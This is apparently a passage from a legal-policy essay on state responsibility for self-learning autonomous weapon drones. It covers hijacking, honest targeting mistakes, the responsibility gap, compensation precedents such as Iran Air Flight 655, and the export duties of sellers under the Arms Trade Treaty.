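The neutral country could otherwise use Article 8 and show that the employees were acting on the owner's instructions or under its control. The choice of article matters if the employees exceeded their instructions. Under Articles 5 and 7, the owner is responsible even if they ignored their instructions. Under Article 8, a state is generally not responsible when outsiders carry out its lawful instructions unlawfully, unless it had effective control of them. An owner could therefore reduce its legal exposure by leaving its contractors' status vague, so its neighbours have good reason to ask about that status in advance.

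The supplier's home country is not responsible merely because the company has its headquarters there. Even a government that owns the company is not responsible for everything the company does, but it would be responsible if it used its ownership to bring about the strike.

### When a state answers for losing its weapon

When somebody else takes over the drone, the strike no longer counts as an act of the state that owns it. But that state's soldiers and officials may have left the drone open to takeover, or failed to respond once it happened. These omissions are attributable to the state, which is responsible for them if they broke an obligation.

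The best precedent is the Corfu Channel case. In 1946 British warships struck mines in Albanian waters. According to the Commission, another state had laid them, but the International Court of Justice held Albania responsible for its own failure to warn anyone, because Albania knew or must have known about the mines. The court applied similar reasoning to Iran after a crowd seized the American embassy in Tehran in 1979. The seizure was not at first an act of the state, but Iran was responsible for failing to protect the embassy.

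Suppose the owner's army loses control of the drone and sees it turn towards the border half an hour before it hits the market. If the army told nobody, the neutral country has a strong claim, at least if the drone took off from the owner's territory. Albania's duty was not to let others use its territory to harm foreign states, which fits less well if the drone took off from a ship. The claim may also be weaker if the army knew only that it had lost contact, as often happens when drones are jammed.

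A claim that the owner should have prevented the takeover is harder to make, because no treaty sets a security standard for a weapon's command link. Boutin argues that states must ensure compliance with international law while they develop or buy military AI. In her view, they must test what they acquire, wilful blindness is no excuse, and a state can be responsible before anyone has been hurt. But the duties she relies on mainly concern whether the weapon can be used lawfully, and an owner may be able to use a drone lawfully even if it is easy to steal. The neutral country would have to argue that the duty to ensure respect for the law includes keeping weapons away from people who will break it.

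If such a duty exists, the owner's choices would be the evidence of whether it was met. A state could show that it had taken care if it gave every drone its own key and made permissions expire after 30 minutes. That would be harder to show if it used one key for the whole fleet, or let its drones learn to fly through valleys where no stop order could reach them.

Both states can be responsible at the same time, the captor for the strike and the owner for its carelessness, and the neutral country can bring a claim against each. Under the most literal reading of the second proposed rule, the owner would stay responsible for everything the drone did. An enemy could then steal a drone, bomb a market with it and leave the owner responsible for the attack. The rule seems to make more sense if it prevents an owner from blaming its weapon's learning and holds it responsible for its own security failures,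 while the captor answers for what it does with the weapon.

A state whose drone has hit a market will be tempted to blame a hijacker, and it will hold the command logs that could disprove this. The International Court of Justice recognised a similar problem in the Corfu Channel case. Because Albania controlled the waters where the evidence was, the court allowed Britain to rely more freely on circumstantial evidence. A neutral country could ask for the same treatment if the deploying state refused to release its logs, although no court has yet extended this reasoning from a state's territory to its software.

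## What happens when nobody intended the harm

The neutral government whose market the drone bombed must prove that the strike was the act of a particular state and that it breached an international obligation. The breach would be easy to show if an officer had picked the market as a target, but it is harder to show if the drone had learned from a month of honest feedback that rows of covered trucks are supply depots, and everyone involved was trying to hit a depot.

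### When a mistake breaks the law

The rules on state responsibility do not themselves require fault. Whether a state must have intended the harm, or been careless, depends on the duty it allegedly breached.

The neutral country can rely on the duty of states at war to respect neutral territory, a duty that leaves little room for excuses. In April 1944 American bombers hit the Swiss town of Schaffhausen by mistake, killing about 40 people, and the United States paid Switzerland compensation. If the market had been in the enemy's country, the enemy would have to rely on the law that governs attacks, where the attackers' state of mind matters more.

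*Retaining Human Responsibility in the Development and Use of Autonomous Weapon Systems* (Bo, Bruun and Boulanin, SIPRI, 2022) examines the main duties. The principle of distinction forbids making civilians the object of an attack. Some lawyers think this covers only deliberate attacks, while others think it also covers careless ones. An attacker who did not care whether the target was civilian may also have broken the ban on indiscriminate attacks.

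Proportionality depends on the harm an attacker expects, so a commander who reasonably expects no civilian deaths does not breach it even if 20 people die. The duty to take precautions requires attackers to do everything feasible to verify their target. A state breaches this duty if its forces skip a check they could have made, even if their mistake is sincere.

In *Military Artificial Intelligence and the Principle of Distinction* (Israel Law Review, 2022), Pacholska asks what happens if nobody skipped a step. In her hypothetical case, an automatic gun guards a military base and looks for people who carry weapons and ignore warnings. One night, villagers fleeing an attack approach the base carrying machetes for protection, and do not react to the warning lights and loudspeakers. The gun identifies them as a threat, human sentries confirm this, and the commander authorises it to fire.

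Pacholska concludes that if the commander could have done nothing more to check, the state has broken no rule and owes no reparation. The result would be the same if the sentries had made the mistake without software. In her view, the difficulty comes from an old gap in the law of war, not from AI.

She calls the support for this reading modest. In 2005 a claims commission found considerable evidence that Eritrean shelling had destroyed civilian property in Ethiopia, but no evidence that Eritrea had meant to target civilians or otherwise acted unlawfully. In 2017 Britain's High Court described the principle of distinction as a ban on intentional attacks, and Israel, New Zealand and the United States have taken similar positions. Other lawyers reply that the treaties require intent for the war crime of attacking civilians but do not mention it in the basic rule.

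Governments also disagree about malfunctions. According to Bo and colleagues, the United States holds that unintended harm from an accident or malfunction does not in itself violate the law of war. Switzerland holds that states remain legally responsible for unlawful harm by their autonomous weapons, even when a malfunction causes it.

Pacholska is probably right that the gap is older than AI, but learning could make it matter more often. A weapon that changes every night can keep making new mistakes, and the army may call each one honest, though it would have more trouble calling them reasonable. Once one drone has attacked a row of market trucks, the army has been warned and can't easily excuse a second attack of the same kind.

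### What the army could have foreseen

The *Guiding Principles for the Development and Use of LAWS* (lethal autonomous weapon systems) hold people responsible for a weapon's intended effects and for its "unintended but foreseeable effects". The Canberra Working Group, a group of scholars and practitioners who met in Australia in April 2019, proposed these principles without taking a position on whether states should have such weapons.

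How foreseeable the strike on the market was depends on how one describes it. Nobody could have foreseen that this drone would hit this market that morning. But an engineer who looked at a month of feedback about rows of covered trucks could have foreseen that the drone might attack other such rows, including civilian ones. And anybody could have foreseen that a weapon that changes every night without being tested might eventually do something wrong.

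It seems more reasonable to hold an army responsible when the kind of mistake its weapon made was foreseeable than to require that the army foresaw the exact strike, which would excuse almost everything a self-learning weapon does. Requiring only that something might go wrong would make the army responsible for every harm. Courts often apply a similar test to the kind of mistake in ordinary negligence cases, and it also gives armies a reason to check what their weapons have been learning.

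The Canberra Working Group is right that even self-learning systems "can only function in accordance with their programming", but this doesn't make their actions foreseeable. For example, the drone was following its programming exactly when it struck the marketplace.

The group would also limit how long a weapon may operate autonomously, to keep the risk below the threshold of reasonable foreseeability. For a self-learning weapon, the limit depends on how fast learning can raise its error rate. Suppose tests show that a drone attacks one in every 10,000 civilian trucks it meets, and its commander will accept up to 10 in 10,000. Its engineers can guarantee that a night's learning never multiplies the rate by more than 1.5. The rate could be as high as 7.6 in 10,000 after five nights and 11.4 after six, so the army would have to test the drone again after the sixth night before flying it. If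 the engineers could not guarantee any upper limit, then by this reasoning the army would have to test the drone after every night of learning.

The legal scholar Chengeta objects that guidance on using such weapons cannot set aside the question of whether some of them are unlawful. He also argues that people can be legally responsible for everything a weapon does only if they have a certain level of control over it, and that some designs do not allow this control. His objection is strongest for weapons that learn in flight, because a test of foreseeability is of little use if nobody can foresee what the weapon will do.

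### Whether fielding the weapon is the fault

In a second version of Pacholska's case, the gun fires on the villagers without human approval. She concludes that this time the state has broken the law, because its forces did not do everything feasible to verify the target. The commander's wrongful act was to use a weapon that could attack without this check. The same reasoning could apply to an officer who launches a drone that nobody has tested since it last learned something.

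Every weapon is unpredictable to some degree, though, and a gunner does not break the law whenever a shell lands off target. The duty to take precautions offers a way to separate lawful accidents from unlawful attacks, because it requires attackers to take all feasible precautions to choose weapons that avoid or minimise harm to civilians. An army that could have used a locked drone, retrained and tested at base, would struggle to justify sending an untested self-learning one over a busy road. Its case would be stronger if it had evidence from before the strike that the locked drone would kill more civilians.

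West (2024), in *Moving toward Best Practices in Accountability and Military Use of AI*, argues that the existing rules on the responsibility of commanders and states are sufficient. In her view, the main task is to provide the predictability, training and discipline that commanders need before they can answer for an AI system. A self-learning weapon makes the first two harder to provide, because its behavior is less predictable and operators who trained on last month's version may have learned to trust it in situations where it no longer works.

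It can be unfair to fault the commander for deciding to use the weapon. Pacholska gives the example of a complex weapon that passed its legal review and then malfunctioned in conditions like those it was tested in. She suggests that the law might one day attribute the conduct of fully autonomous weapons directly to the state, so that the state would be responsible even if no commander had done wrong. This would protect the commander, but it could invite the argument that the weapon had deserted.

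The fault may also lie in an inadequate weapons review. But Bo and colleagues point out that there are few agreed standards for conducting one, and that other states are unlikely to complain about a poor review unless it has led to harm.

### Force majeure and technical errors

A government could also plead force majeure, which excuses a state if an irresistible force or an unforeseen event beyond its control makes it materially impossible to meet its obligations. The International Law Commission gives the example of bad weather that diverts a state's aircraft into another country. Lawyers usually treat a simple mechanical failure of a weapon as force majeure, according to Pacholska, but a flaw in the weapon's design may make the state responsible for a poor weapons review.

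A drone learning the wrong lesson is more like a design flaw than a natural disaster. Its software did what the engineers built it to do, using feedback from the army's own operators. Under Article 23 of the Commission's articles, a state cannot plead force majeure if its own conduct caused the situation, alone or in combination with other factors, or if it assumed the risk.

The state has a possible reply on both points. The Commission accepts that a state may contribute to an event unwittingly and in good faith without losing the defence. It also holds that a state loses the defence by assuming a risk only if it does so unequivocally, and fielding the weapon may not meet that test. But the event must also have been unforeseen, which is hard to argue if the mistake was of a foreseeable kind, and nothing made it materially impossible to leave the drone on the ground. Even a successful plea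 would leave open whether the state should compensate the victims.

Governments can abuse the excuse that harm was unintended. Pacholska cites UN experts who were troubled by how often investigators for the Saudi-led coalition in Yemen blamed civilian losses on "technical error" with no apparent change in the coalition's procedures.

### The responsibility gap

Some philosophers think that nobody can fairly be blamed for what a learning machine does. In *The Responsibility Gap* (2004), Andreas Matthias argued that we hold people responsible for a machine because they control it. When a machine learns from experience, its makers and operators can no longer predict and control what it does, so blaming them becomes unjust, and the machine cannot take the blame either.

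Robert Sparrow applied a similar argument to weapons in *Killer Robots* (2007). A programmer can say the system was meant to make choices he could not predict, a commander can say he did not choose the target, and punishing a machine makes no sense. Sparrow believed that a just war requires someone to be responsible for its deaths, and concluded that armies should not use such weapons.

Criminal law has a similar difficulty. In *War Torts*, Crootof (2016) imagines an autonomous vessel that patrols for enemy warships and sinks a cruise ship. War crimes require a person to act wilfully, which usually means intentionally or recklessly, and in this case nobody may have done so. According to Bo and colleagues, lawyers still disagree about whether recklessness is enough. If it is, a commander who launched his drones knowing that they had begun to attack civilian trucks might be guilty, but one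 who had no warning would not be.

Commanders can also be liable for their subordinates' crimes if they knew or should have known about them and failed to prevent or punish them. This rule does not help much here, because it requires a subordinate who committed a crime, and a drone cannot commit one.

Courts could close much of the gap by treating negligence as a war crime, but Crootof opposes this. Armies accept some unintended civilian deaths in every war, so a negligence standard could turn every commander into a war criminal. Prosecutors would then bring few cases, or choose them for political reasons, and the term "war crime" would lose its force. Punishing careless use of autonomous weapons but not equally careless use of other weapons would also be hard to defend. National law can be stricter. In 1979 an American military appeals court suggested that armed forces have a special need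 to punish killings caused by simple negligence, because carelessness is so dangerous in the military.

The usual reply to the responsibility gap is that a state can be responsible even if no individual is guilty. Suppose the testers never included a market in the drone's tests, the operators marked hits without checking them, and an officer postponed a new test for a week. None of them committed a war crime, and each lapse may seem minor on its own. But they all worked for the state, and together their lapses could amount to a failure to take feasible precautions.

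However, the state is responsible only if it breached an obligation. In the first version of Pacholska's case, everyone took reasonable care, so the state is no more responsible than the commander. The reply also wouldn't satisfy Sparrow, because he wanted a person to bear moral responsibility for the deaths, and compensation from the state doesn't achieve that.

### What states pay in practice

A state that has committed a breach must end it and make full reparation. It has to restore what it can and pay for the rest. If neither is enough, it must give what lawyers call satisfaction, such as an admission or a formal apology.

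Other governments can also demand this. Zigane explains that states owe it to the whole international community to follow the fundamental rules of humanitarian law, so any state may invoke a breach. It may also take lawful measures to stop the violations, such as suspending arms exports. But she finds that governments are reluctant to do so because of their alliances, military ties and the money they make from selling arms.

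Courts rarely get to decide either, because the International Court of Justice can hear a dispute only if both states have consented. When Crootof wrote in 2016, only 72 of the 193 UN members had accepted the court's jurisdiction in advance, and Britain was the only permanent member of the Security Council among them.

The downing of Iran Air Flight 655 shows how long an unintended killing can take to settle. On 3 July 1988 the American cruiser Vincennes shot down the airliner over the Strait of Hormuz, killing all 290 people on board, 66 of them children. In Crootof's account, the ship's Aegis combat system was running in a semi-autonomous mode and mislabelled the plane as an F-14 fighter, and the crew authorised the system to fire despite data suggesting the plane was no threat. The US Navy's own inquiry found that Aegis had worked properly and that the crew had misread its data under stress.

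The United States soon offered to compensate the families but would not accept that it had committed a crime. Iran took the case to the International Court of Justice, and the two governments settled in February 1996, more than seven years after the attack. In the agreement they filed with the court, the United States promised to pay $131.8 million in "full and final settlement". An award of the Iran-United States Claims Tribunal (1996) records that $61.8 million of this was for the airliner case.

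The Spokesman-Review reported that the families would receive $300,000 for each victim who had earned a wage and $150,000 for each who had not, and that the other $70 million settled banking claims. The two governments disagreed about what the money was for. Iran's state news agency reported that $30 million was for the lost aircraft, but American officials denied this.

The United States expressed deep regret in the settlement but never admitted fault. The case ended before judgment, so the court never ruled on whether such a mistake breaches international law.

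Most payments are smaller and involve no court. They are called ex gratia payments because the state makes them as a favour, without admitting a legal duty. According to Crootof, the United States paid about $32 million between 2001 and early 2007 to injured civilians and bereaved families in Afghanistan and Iraq. People can receive these payments without suing, but the state decides who gets them and how much. A payment is also weak evidence of whether the state thinks it broke the law. Pacholska notes that the United States made condolence payments after its 2015 air strike on a Médecins Sans Frontières hospital in Kunduz, a strike that many people considered an obvious violation.

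### Strict liability and war torts

Crootof proposes a separate category of "war torts", named after the part of domestic law that compensates people for injuries. A war tort would be a serious violation of humanitarian law for which a state must pay, whether or not anyone is guilty of a crime. For autonomous weapons, she recommends strict liability, meaning the state pays for the harm even if it took all reasonable care.

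One of her reasons is that victims will find it nearly impossible to prove who was careless in designing, building or using such a complex weapon. Another is that strict liability affects how often a state uses the weapon as well as how carefully it does so. Suppose each flight of a drone is worth $2,000 to an army and causes an average of $3,000 in harm to civilians, even with all reasonable care. The army will keep flying the drone if it pays only for carelessness, but if it has to pay for all the harm, it will use the drone only where fewer civilians are at risk.

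Space law offers a precedent, because it makes states liable for damage on the ground from the objects they launch. In 1978 a Soviet satellite with a nuclear reactor scattered radioactive debris over northern Canada. The Soviet Union eventually paid three million Canadian dollars, about half of what Canada had asked for.

If Pacholska is right about honest mistakes, a state might owe nothing for them under Crootof's first proposal, because a war tort requires a serious violation of humanitarian law and a reasonable mistake may not violate it at all. The later *War Torts* (Crootof 2022) avoids this problem by proposing that states pay for acts in armed conflict that harm civilians, whether or not those acts are lawful.

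| Remedy | What the claimant must show | Whether it covers an honest and reasonable mistake |
|---|---|---|
| Reparation under existing law | The state breached an obligation | Only if the duty does not depend on intent or care |
| Voluntary payment | Whatever the state asks for | Yes, if the state chooses to pay |
| War torts, 2016 proposal | An autonomous weapon's action was a serious violation | Unclear |
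| War torts, 2022 proposal | An act in armed conflict harmed civilians | Yes |

The broader version also answers an objection to singling out autonomous weapons. If an army had to pay for every mistake by a drone but not for a reasonable mistake by an artillery crew, it might use artillery where a drone would have killed fewer people.

A harder objection is that rich states could afford the compensation. At the rates in the Iran Air settlement, the 20 deaths at the market would cost at most $6 million, a tiny sum for a large military. It might be a far greater burden for poorer states.

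States would also have to agree to such a system. Crootof thinks they might, because they seem to object more to moral blame than to paying, and a war tort would let them accept responsibility without confessing to a crime. The American offer to the families of Flight 655 supports this view. But a government that can already choose whether to pay has little reason to accept a duty to pay.

### What a claimant would have to prove

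Under existing law, the neutral government would need records that connect the strike to a particular failure:

- the version of the software that was running, to show whether anyone had tested it
- the drone's sensor recordings and how it classified the trucks
- the feedback it had learned from since its last test, to show that this kind of mistake was foreseeable
- the test results, the weapons review and any reports of earlier errors, to show what the army knew
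- the launch order, with its limits on area and time and the name of the officer who approved it

The Canberra Working Group suggests that an authorising officer sign out each autonomous aircraft, as officers in some air forces already do for bombers, and take responsibility for a list of checks. These include the software updates and the criteria for attacking a target. For a self-learning weapon, the list would also need to cover what the software had learned since the last flight.

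Bo and colleagues expect digital logs to help investigators, but warn that an AI system may still be too opaque to show why it acted as it did. Investigators may not need a full explanation. They could run the drone's recording of the market through each night's version of its software. If Monday's version spares the trucks and Tuesday's attacks them, something the drone learned in between caused the change, and investigators can find out who supplied the feedback it learned from and whether anyone checked it.

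The deploying state holds nearly all of these records and has good reason to keep them secret. If the dispute reached a court, the neutral government could ask to rely more freely on circumstantial evidence, as Britain was allowed to in the Corfu Channel case. Under strict liability, the neutral government could begin its case with the serial numbers on the wreckage and proof of who died.

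## What a state that sells such weapons owes

The drone that struck the market may have come from a third country, whose engineers trained its model and whose government approved the sale. That government did not deploy the drone, and apart from the strict rule on aid or assistance, the law of state responsibility gives the victims little basis for holding it responsible. The third proposed rule would give sellers further duties of their own, because their existing ones mostly concern the decision to sell, and a weapon that learns may change most after the sale.

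### What the Arms Trade Treaty requires

Article 6 of *The Arms Trade Treaty* (United Nations, 2013) bars exporting states that have joined it from authorising a transfer that would break a UN arms embargo or their other treaty obligations. They must also refuse a transfer if they know, when deciding whether to authorise it, that the buyer would use the arms for genocide, crimes against humanity, attacks on civilians or other war crimes.

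If Article 6 does not rule out the sale, Article 7 requires the exporter to assess whether the arms would undermine peace and security, and whether someone could use them to commit a serious violation of humanitarian or human rights law. The exporter must also consider ways to reduce these risks, such as a programme agreed with the buyer. If an "overriding risk" remains, it must refuse the sale. The treaty does not define that phrase, so two governments can reach opposite conclusions about the same buyer.

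Article 11 requires the exporter to assess the risk that the arms will be diverted to someone it did not authorise. If it later detects a diversion, it must take appropriate measures, which may include warning other states that could be affected.

These articles cover a takeover better than they cover a weapon that changes sides through learning. If an armed group captures a drone and loads its own keys, that is diversion. A drone that learns to attack its owner's trucks is still in the hands of the authorised buyer, and its attacks may not break humanitarian law. An exporter could consider that danger only as a threat to peace and security, which is plausible if a whole fleet changes sides but not if one drone does.

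The treaty applies to eight categories of arms, including combat aircraft, warships and missiles, and mentions neither drones nor software. A large armed drone most naturally counts as a combat aircraft. A small loitering munition is harder to classify because the treaty's minimum definitions come from the UN's register of conventional arms, which generally counts a missile only if it can reach at least 25 kilometres. The treaty encourages states to cover a broader range of arms but does not require it.

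Software sent after the sale is even harder to regulate under the treaty. Article 4 extends the risk assessment to parts, but only when they are exported in a form that makes it possible to assemble a complete weapon. A new AI model for a drone that the buyer already owns probably does not qualify, even if it changes what the drone attacks. If the exporting state learns something worrying after granting a licence, the treaty only encourages it to reassess.

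Several major exporters are outside the treaty. The United States signed it but told the UN in 2019 that it did not intend to ratify. Israel and Turkey have signed but not ratified it, and Russia and Iran never signed. China joined in 2020, and Britain, France, Germany and Italy are also parties. The treaty's gap in coverage is especially large for drones. Udinmwen (2026), in *Most U.S. drone shipments went to Ukraine while Iran’s went to Russia*, reports SIPRI figures in which the United States and Iran are the two largest exporters of military drones in recent years.

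### The duty to ensure respect

The Geneva Conventions of 1949 bind every state. Their shared first article obliges states to "respect and to ensure respect for" the Conventions in all circumstances. SIPRI's *Regulating transfers of AI algorithms, training data and models* counts this duty among those that apply to arms exports, but governments disagree about what it requires.

The ICRC thinks a state must also try to make other states comply with the laws of war. In its view, a state may not supply weapons if it expects the buyer to use them to violate those laws, and must use its influence to stop violations that are under way. The United States accepts a duty to ensure that its own forces, and those acting on its behalf, comply, but denies that it has a legal duty to ensure that others do.

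The International Court of Justice has leaned towards the broader reading without settling how far it goes. In its 1986 Nicaragua judgment, it held that the United States must not encourage the contras to break the Conventions. In April 2024 it refused Nicaragua's request for emergency orders against German arms exports to Israel, but it reminded all states of their obligations when they transfer arms to parties to a conflict, to avoid the risk of violations.

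The disagreement matters most after delivery. If the seller's engineers see in recordings from the buyer's drones that the drones have begun to attack civilian trucks, the broad reading requires the seller to do something about it, while the narrow one requires only that it not encourage or assist the attacks. If the seller then licenses more drones, its knowledge of the attacks also makes it easier to show that it broke Article 6 of the treaty. A cautious seller might therefore prefer not to receive the recordings, and a duty to monitor would have to overcome that incentive.

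### National rules and recent changes

Members of the European Union must refuse a licence if there is a clear risk that the buyer will use the arms in serious violations of humanitarian law. Britain applies a similar test in its guidance. American law requires buyers to get consent before they pass American weapons on, and the government checks that buyers store and use the weapons as agreed (end-use monitoring).

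The United States has been loosening its controls on drone exports. Under the Missile Technology Control Regime, a voluntary arrangement among 35 states, members are supposed to refuse almost all exports of drones that can carry 500 kilograms over 300 kilometres. In 2020 the United States exempted many that fly slower than 800 kilometres an hour, and President Biden kept that policy, according to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S.-Proposed Missile Technology Control Regime Changes*. In September 2025 the State Department went further and began to review drone sales much as it reviews sales of fighter aircraft. *U.S. Reinterprets MTCR Rules to Fast Track Drone Sales* (Kuramitsu, 2025) cites a Reuters report that this could allow Saudi Arabia to buy more than 100 large armed MQ-9 drones.

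In February 2026, the White House issued an executive order, *Establishing an America First Arms Transfer Strategy*, that gave the Pentagon 90 days to set criteria for which weapons need "enhanced" end-use monitoring. The order also directs officials to remove inefficiencies from the process for giving buyers permission to resell. The Stimson Center's *The America First Arms Transfer Strategy Reorders US Arms Transfer Priorities* concludes that these instructions mostly imply less regulation. Clear criteria could still help if they required enhanced monitoring for weapons that buyers can retrain.

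The Commerce Department has relaxed its rules for drones with civilian uses. In August 2026 its Bureau of Industry and Security (2026) removed national security controls from many drones that can fly for less than three hours, and from the related software. The previous limit was 30 minutes. Steptoe's *Critical Updates to Certain US Export Controls for UAVs* explains that companies can now send those with a range under 300 kilometres to most countries without a licence. Companies still need a licence for certain military users and for drones with sensitive equipment, such as some thermal cameras.

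China, by contrast, has tightened its controls on drone exports. In August 2026 it ordered case-by-case review of drone exports to the United States (Xinhua, *China strengthens export controls on drone-related dual-use items to U.S.*, 2026). Under rules announced in October, exporters also need licences from 18 November for specially designed autopilots and engines, and for some drone technology (Xinhua, *China optimizes, adjusts export control measures for some drone-related items*, 2026). The rules cover some drones that can fly for three hours, and officials said they wanted to prevent "illicit" use in conflicts (New Vision, *China tightens export controls on dual-use drones*, 2026).

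The American thresholds are based on how far a drone flies, how long it stays up and what it carries, not on whether it learns. A commercial drone that flies for two hours and adjusts its own software can therefore face lighter controls than one that flies for four hours and only takes photographs.

### What the proposed duty would add

The proposed rule would require a state that sells such a weapon to make sure that the buyer can use it lawfully and can prevent anyone from altering it without the buyer's approval.

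Existing law requires little of this. *Mitigating the Risk of Autonomous Weapon Misuse by Insurgent Groups* finds no explicit duty in the law of war for states to review weapons they make only for transfer, or to train the recipients. Non-binding texts mostly address the state that uses the weapon. The *CCW GGE LAWS Rolling Text*, a UN draft from December 2025, calls for legal reviews when states acquire autonomous weapons, and the Political Declaration published by Japan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs calls for states to train the people who use or approve military AI. UNIDIR's *Framework of Responsible Industry Behaviour for AI in the Military Domain*, a planned set of guidelines from the UN's disarmament research institute, would cover companies that sell military AI, but compliance would be voluntary.

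Read literally, the words "make sure" would require the seller to guarantee the buyer's conduct for as long as the weapon lasts, which no government could do. It is more realistic to require the seller to take all reasonable steps, before the sale and for as long as it supports the weapon. The seller would then be at fault if it never asked where the buyer keeps its keys, but not if a thief stole them from a careful buyer.

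### One sale from licence to retirement

Suppose a state wants to sell 200 armed drones to a country in a long border war. The drones have locked models, which the buyer can retrain at its own base.

Before granting a licence, the seller's officials review the buyer's record in earlier fighting and inspect its depots. They learn that an armed group overran one depot two years ago. They could refuse the sale, but instead they require the buyer to store the drones and the command keys in different places, so that a group that captures one does not get the other.

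The contract determines most of what follows, because the seller has more influence before it is paid. SIPRI (2026) describes procurement as the phase in which armed forces specify how people will interact with a system, carry out legal reviews and check that it works. The buyer's lawyers can't review the drone without knowing how often it misidentifies vehicles, and the seller holds that information. The seller should hand over its test results, including the conditions in which the drone did badly, even though companies rarely like to tell customers about their products' failures.

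At delivery, the seller trains the operators, the engineers who will retrain the model and the lawyers who will advise on its use. The buyer generates its own command keys, because if the seller generated them, the seller or a spy in its factory could keep a copy.

In the second year, the enemy gets new trucks, and the buyer retrains the model on its own recordings. The drones now run software that the seller has never tested, so the assessment behind the licence is out of date. Under the contract, the buyer runs the old and new versions on the same recordings, has its lawyers review the cases where their results differ, and keeps a record. The seller may want to see the recordings, but the buyer will probably refuse because they show where its army is and how it fights. The two could agree that the buyer reports only how many decisions changed and what its lawyers concluded, but then the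 seller has to trust the report.

In the third year, inspectors visit. Traditional monitoring checks serial numbers and locks, which shows that a drone is still in its depot but not what software it is running. Suppose somebody has secretly altered ten of the 200 drones. If the inspectors examine the software of 20 drones chosen at random, they have a 66% chance of finding at least one altered drone. If they examine 50, the chance is 95%. Alternatively, each drone could report a signed hash of its model, which would let the inspectors check all 200 in minutes. This works only if the drone's checking hardware is intact, so they would still need to open a few drones.

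In the fourth year, another customer's drone fires on a friendly convoy, and the seller traces the fault to the original training data. The seller should warn every buyer within days and send a corrected version. But it also has reasons to stay quiet, since a warning harms sales and reveals the flaw to every buyer's enemies. Article 11 of the treaty requires a state to act when it detects a diversion, but nothing in the treaty requires it to warn of a defect. Warning buyers privately, and the public only after buyers have installed the correction, would reduce the danger.

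In the sixth year, the buyer asks to resell 50 drones to a neighbour. The seller assesses the neighbour as it assessed the buyer. It should also insist that the buyer remove the retrained model. That model classifies the enemy's trucks as hostile, and the neighbour's army may drive the same make. If it does, the drones would attack their new owner's trucks from the first day, without any further learning.

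When the buyer retires the drones in the twelfth year, it has to destroy the aircraft, the keys and every copy of the model, since a thief who finds the model on an old laptop could use it in another drone. The seller may have stopped sending updates years earlier, leaving the buyer to fly drones with known flaws. The contract should therefore state how long the seller will support them.

| Stage of the sale | What the proposed duty would require | Nearest rule for parties to the Arms Trade Treaty |
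|---|---|---|
| Licence | Check storage, keys and record in war | Articles 6, 7 and 11 |
| Delivery | Train operators, engineers and lawyers | Article 16 provides for help on request |
| Retraining by the buyer | Compare versions and review the differences | The exporter is encouraged to reassess |
| Inspection | Check software as well as serial numbers | Article 11 suggests agreed programmes |
| Fault | Warn all buyers and send a correction | None |
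| Resale | Consent, new assessment, removal of the old model | Article 11, and Articles 6 and 7 if the buyer is also a party |
| Retirement | Destroy keys and models | None, though exporters must keep records for ten years |

### Whether the seller should keep access

Remote access would make several of these steps easier. The seller could correct a fault overnight, see that somebody had altered a drone, and disable drones that an armed group had captured or that the buyer was using to bomb civilians. Remote access could also make some sales safer. Kuramitsu cites a Reuters report that the United States has not supplied large drones to Ukraine for fear that their technology would reach the enemy. A government that could disable or erase a captured drone might worry less about this.

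But the buyer would be flying weapons that a foreign state can switch off. The seller might use that power to force a ceasefire, win a trade dispute or help an ally on the other side. And if ten countries each own 200 drones and the seller holds one master key for all of them, anyone who steals the key can disable all 2,000. A foreign supplier's control is more dangerous than a domestic company's because the buyer's courts and voters have no power over a foreign government.

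Buyers already worry about how much control a seller keeps over their weapons. In March 2025, some European politicians asked whether the United States could remotely disable the F-35 fighters it had sold their countries. The Pentagon's F-35 office denied that the aircraft has a "kill switch", but F-35 operators still depend on American parts and software updates.

Part of the conflict could be solved by building drones that accept a new model only if both governments have signed it. The seller could not then change the buyer's drones on its own, and the buyer could not load a model that nobody else had checked. But updates would take longer. If an enemy repainted its trucks, the buyer would have to wait for a foreign official to sign a model retrained to recognize them.

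The same method does not work for the off switch, because no design can avoid giving someone the final say over its use. If disabling a drone requires the buyer's consent, the switch is useless against a buyer who is misusing the drone, but without that requirement the buyer has no protection against a seller who misuses the switch.

Sellers can choose slower forms of control than an instant off switch. They can build in limits before delivery, as the United States reportedly did when it modified the rocket launchers it gave Ukraine in 2022 so that they could not fire long-range missiles. They can also license the software one year at a time. A buyer whose licence will lapse in eight months has time to object, negotiate or find another supplier, which the owner of a drone that stops in mid-battle does not. Slower control would not stop a massacre next week, but it still seems better for most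 sales, because few buyers would accept an instant switch and an enemy would gain much less by stealing a key that works once a year.

### The Kargu-2 in Libya

The best-known case of an exported autonomous weapon comes from Libya. The Kargu-2 is a small Turkish drone that carries an explosive charge and can dive onto its target. In 2021, the UN experts who monitor the arms embargo on Libya reported that drones and autonomous weapons such as the Kargu-2 had hunted down retreating troops loyal to the commander Khalifa Haftar in 2020, as forces of the Tripoli government pursued them. The experts said the autonomous weapons were programmed to attack without a data link to their operator, a "fire, forget and find" capability.

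The UN experts did not identify anyone whom a Kargu-2 had killed, or show that one had chosen its own target in a particular attack, though many newspapers reported the incident as the first time an autonomous weapon had killed somebody. The manufacturer, STM, said that the drone cannot attack unless an operator presses a button. The Future of Life Institute's *AWS Guide for Diplomats* (2024) lists STM among the known makers of autonomous weapons but warns that independently verified accounts of their use are limited. There is also no public evidence that the Kargu-2 kept learning after delivery, so it is not known to be a self-learning weapon.

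It is clearer that the drone should not have been there. The experts treated its transfer as a breach of the embargo, which binds every UN member, including states outside the Arms Trade Treaty. Turkey maintained that it was lawfully helping a recognised government that had asked for support. The Security Council did not penalise Turkey.

Wreckage shows which drone exploded but not whether a person chose its target. A log of each command could have settled that question. If the drone had sent this log to its operator's station, and the contract had required the buyer to keep it, investigators could have asked for it.

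### What courts have done about exports

Campaigners have tried to enforce export rules in court, most prominently over parts for Israel's F-35s. These aircraft are not autonomous weapons, but the cases show how much control a seller keeps after a sale and how willing judges are to make it use that control.

A warehouse in the Netherlands supplies parts to several countries that fly the F-35, under a general licence from 2016. According to Opinio Juris' *Dutch Supreme Court Orders Executive Branch to Reassess Export of F-35 Parts* (2025), the parts are American-supplied, so the Dutch were controlling goods that mostly pass through their country. After the war in Gaza began in October 2023, the minister reassessed the licence and let deliveries to Israel continue. Three Dutch organisations sued and lost at first, but in February 2024 an appeal court found a clear risk of serious violations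 and ordered the exports to stop.

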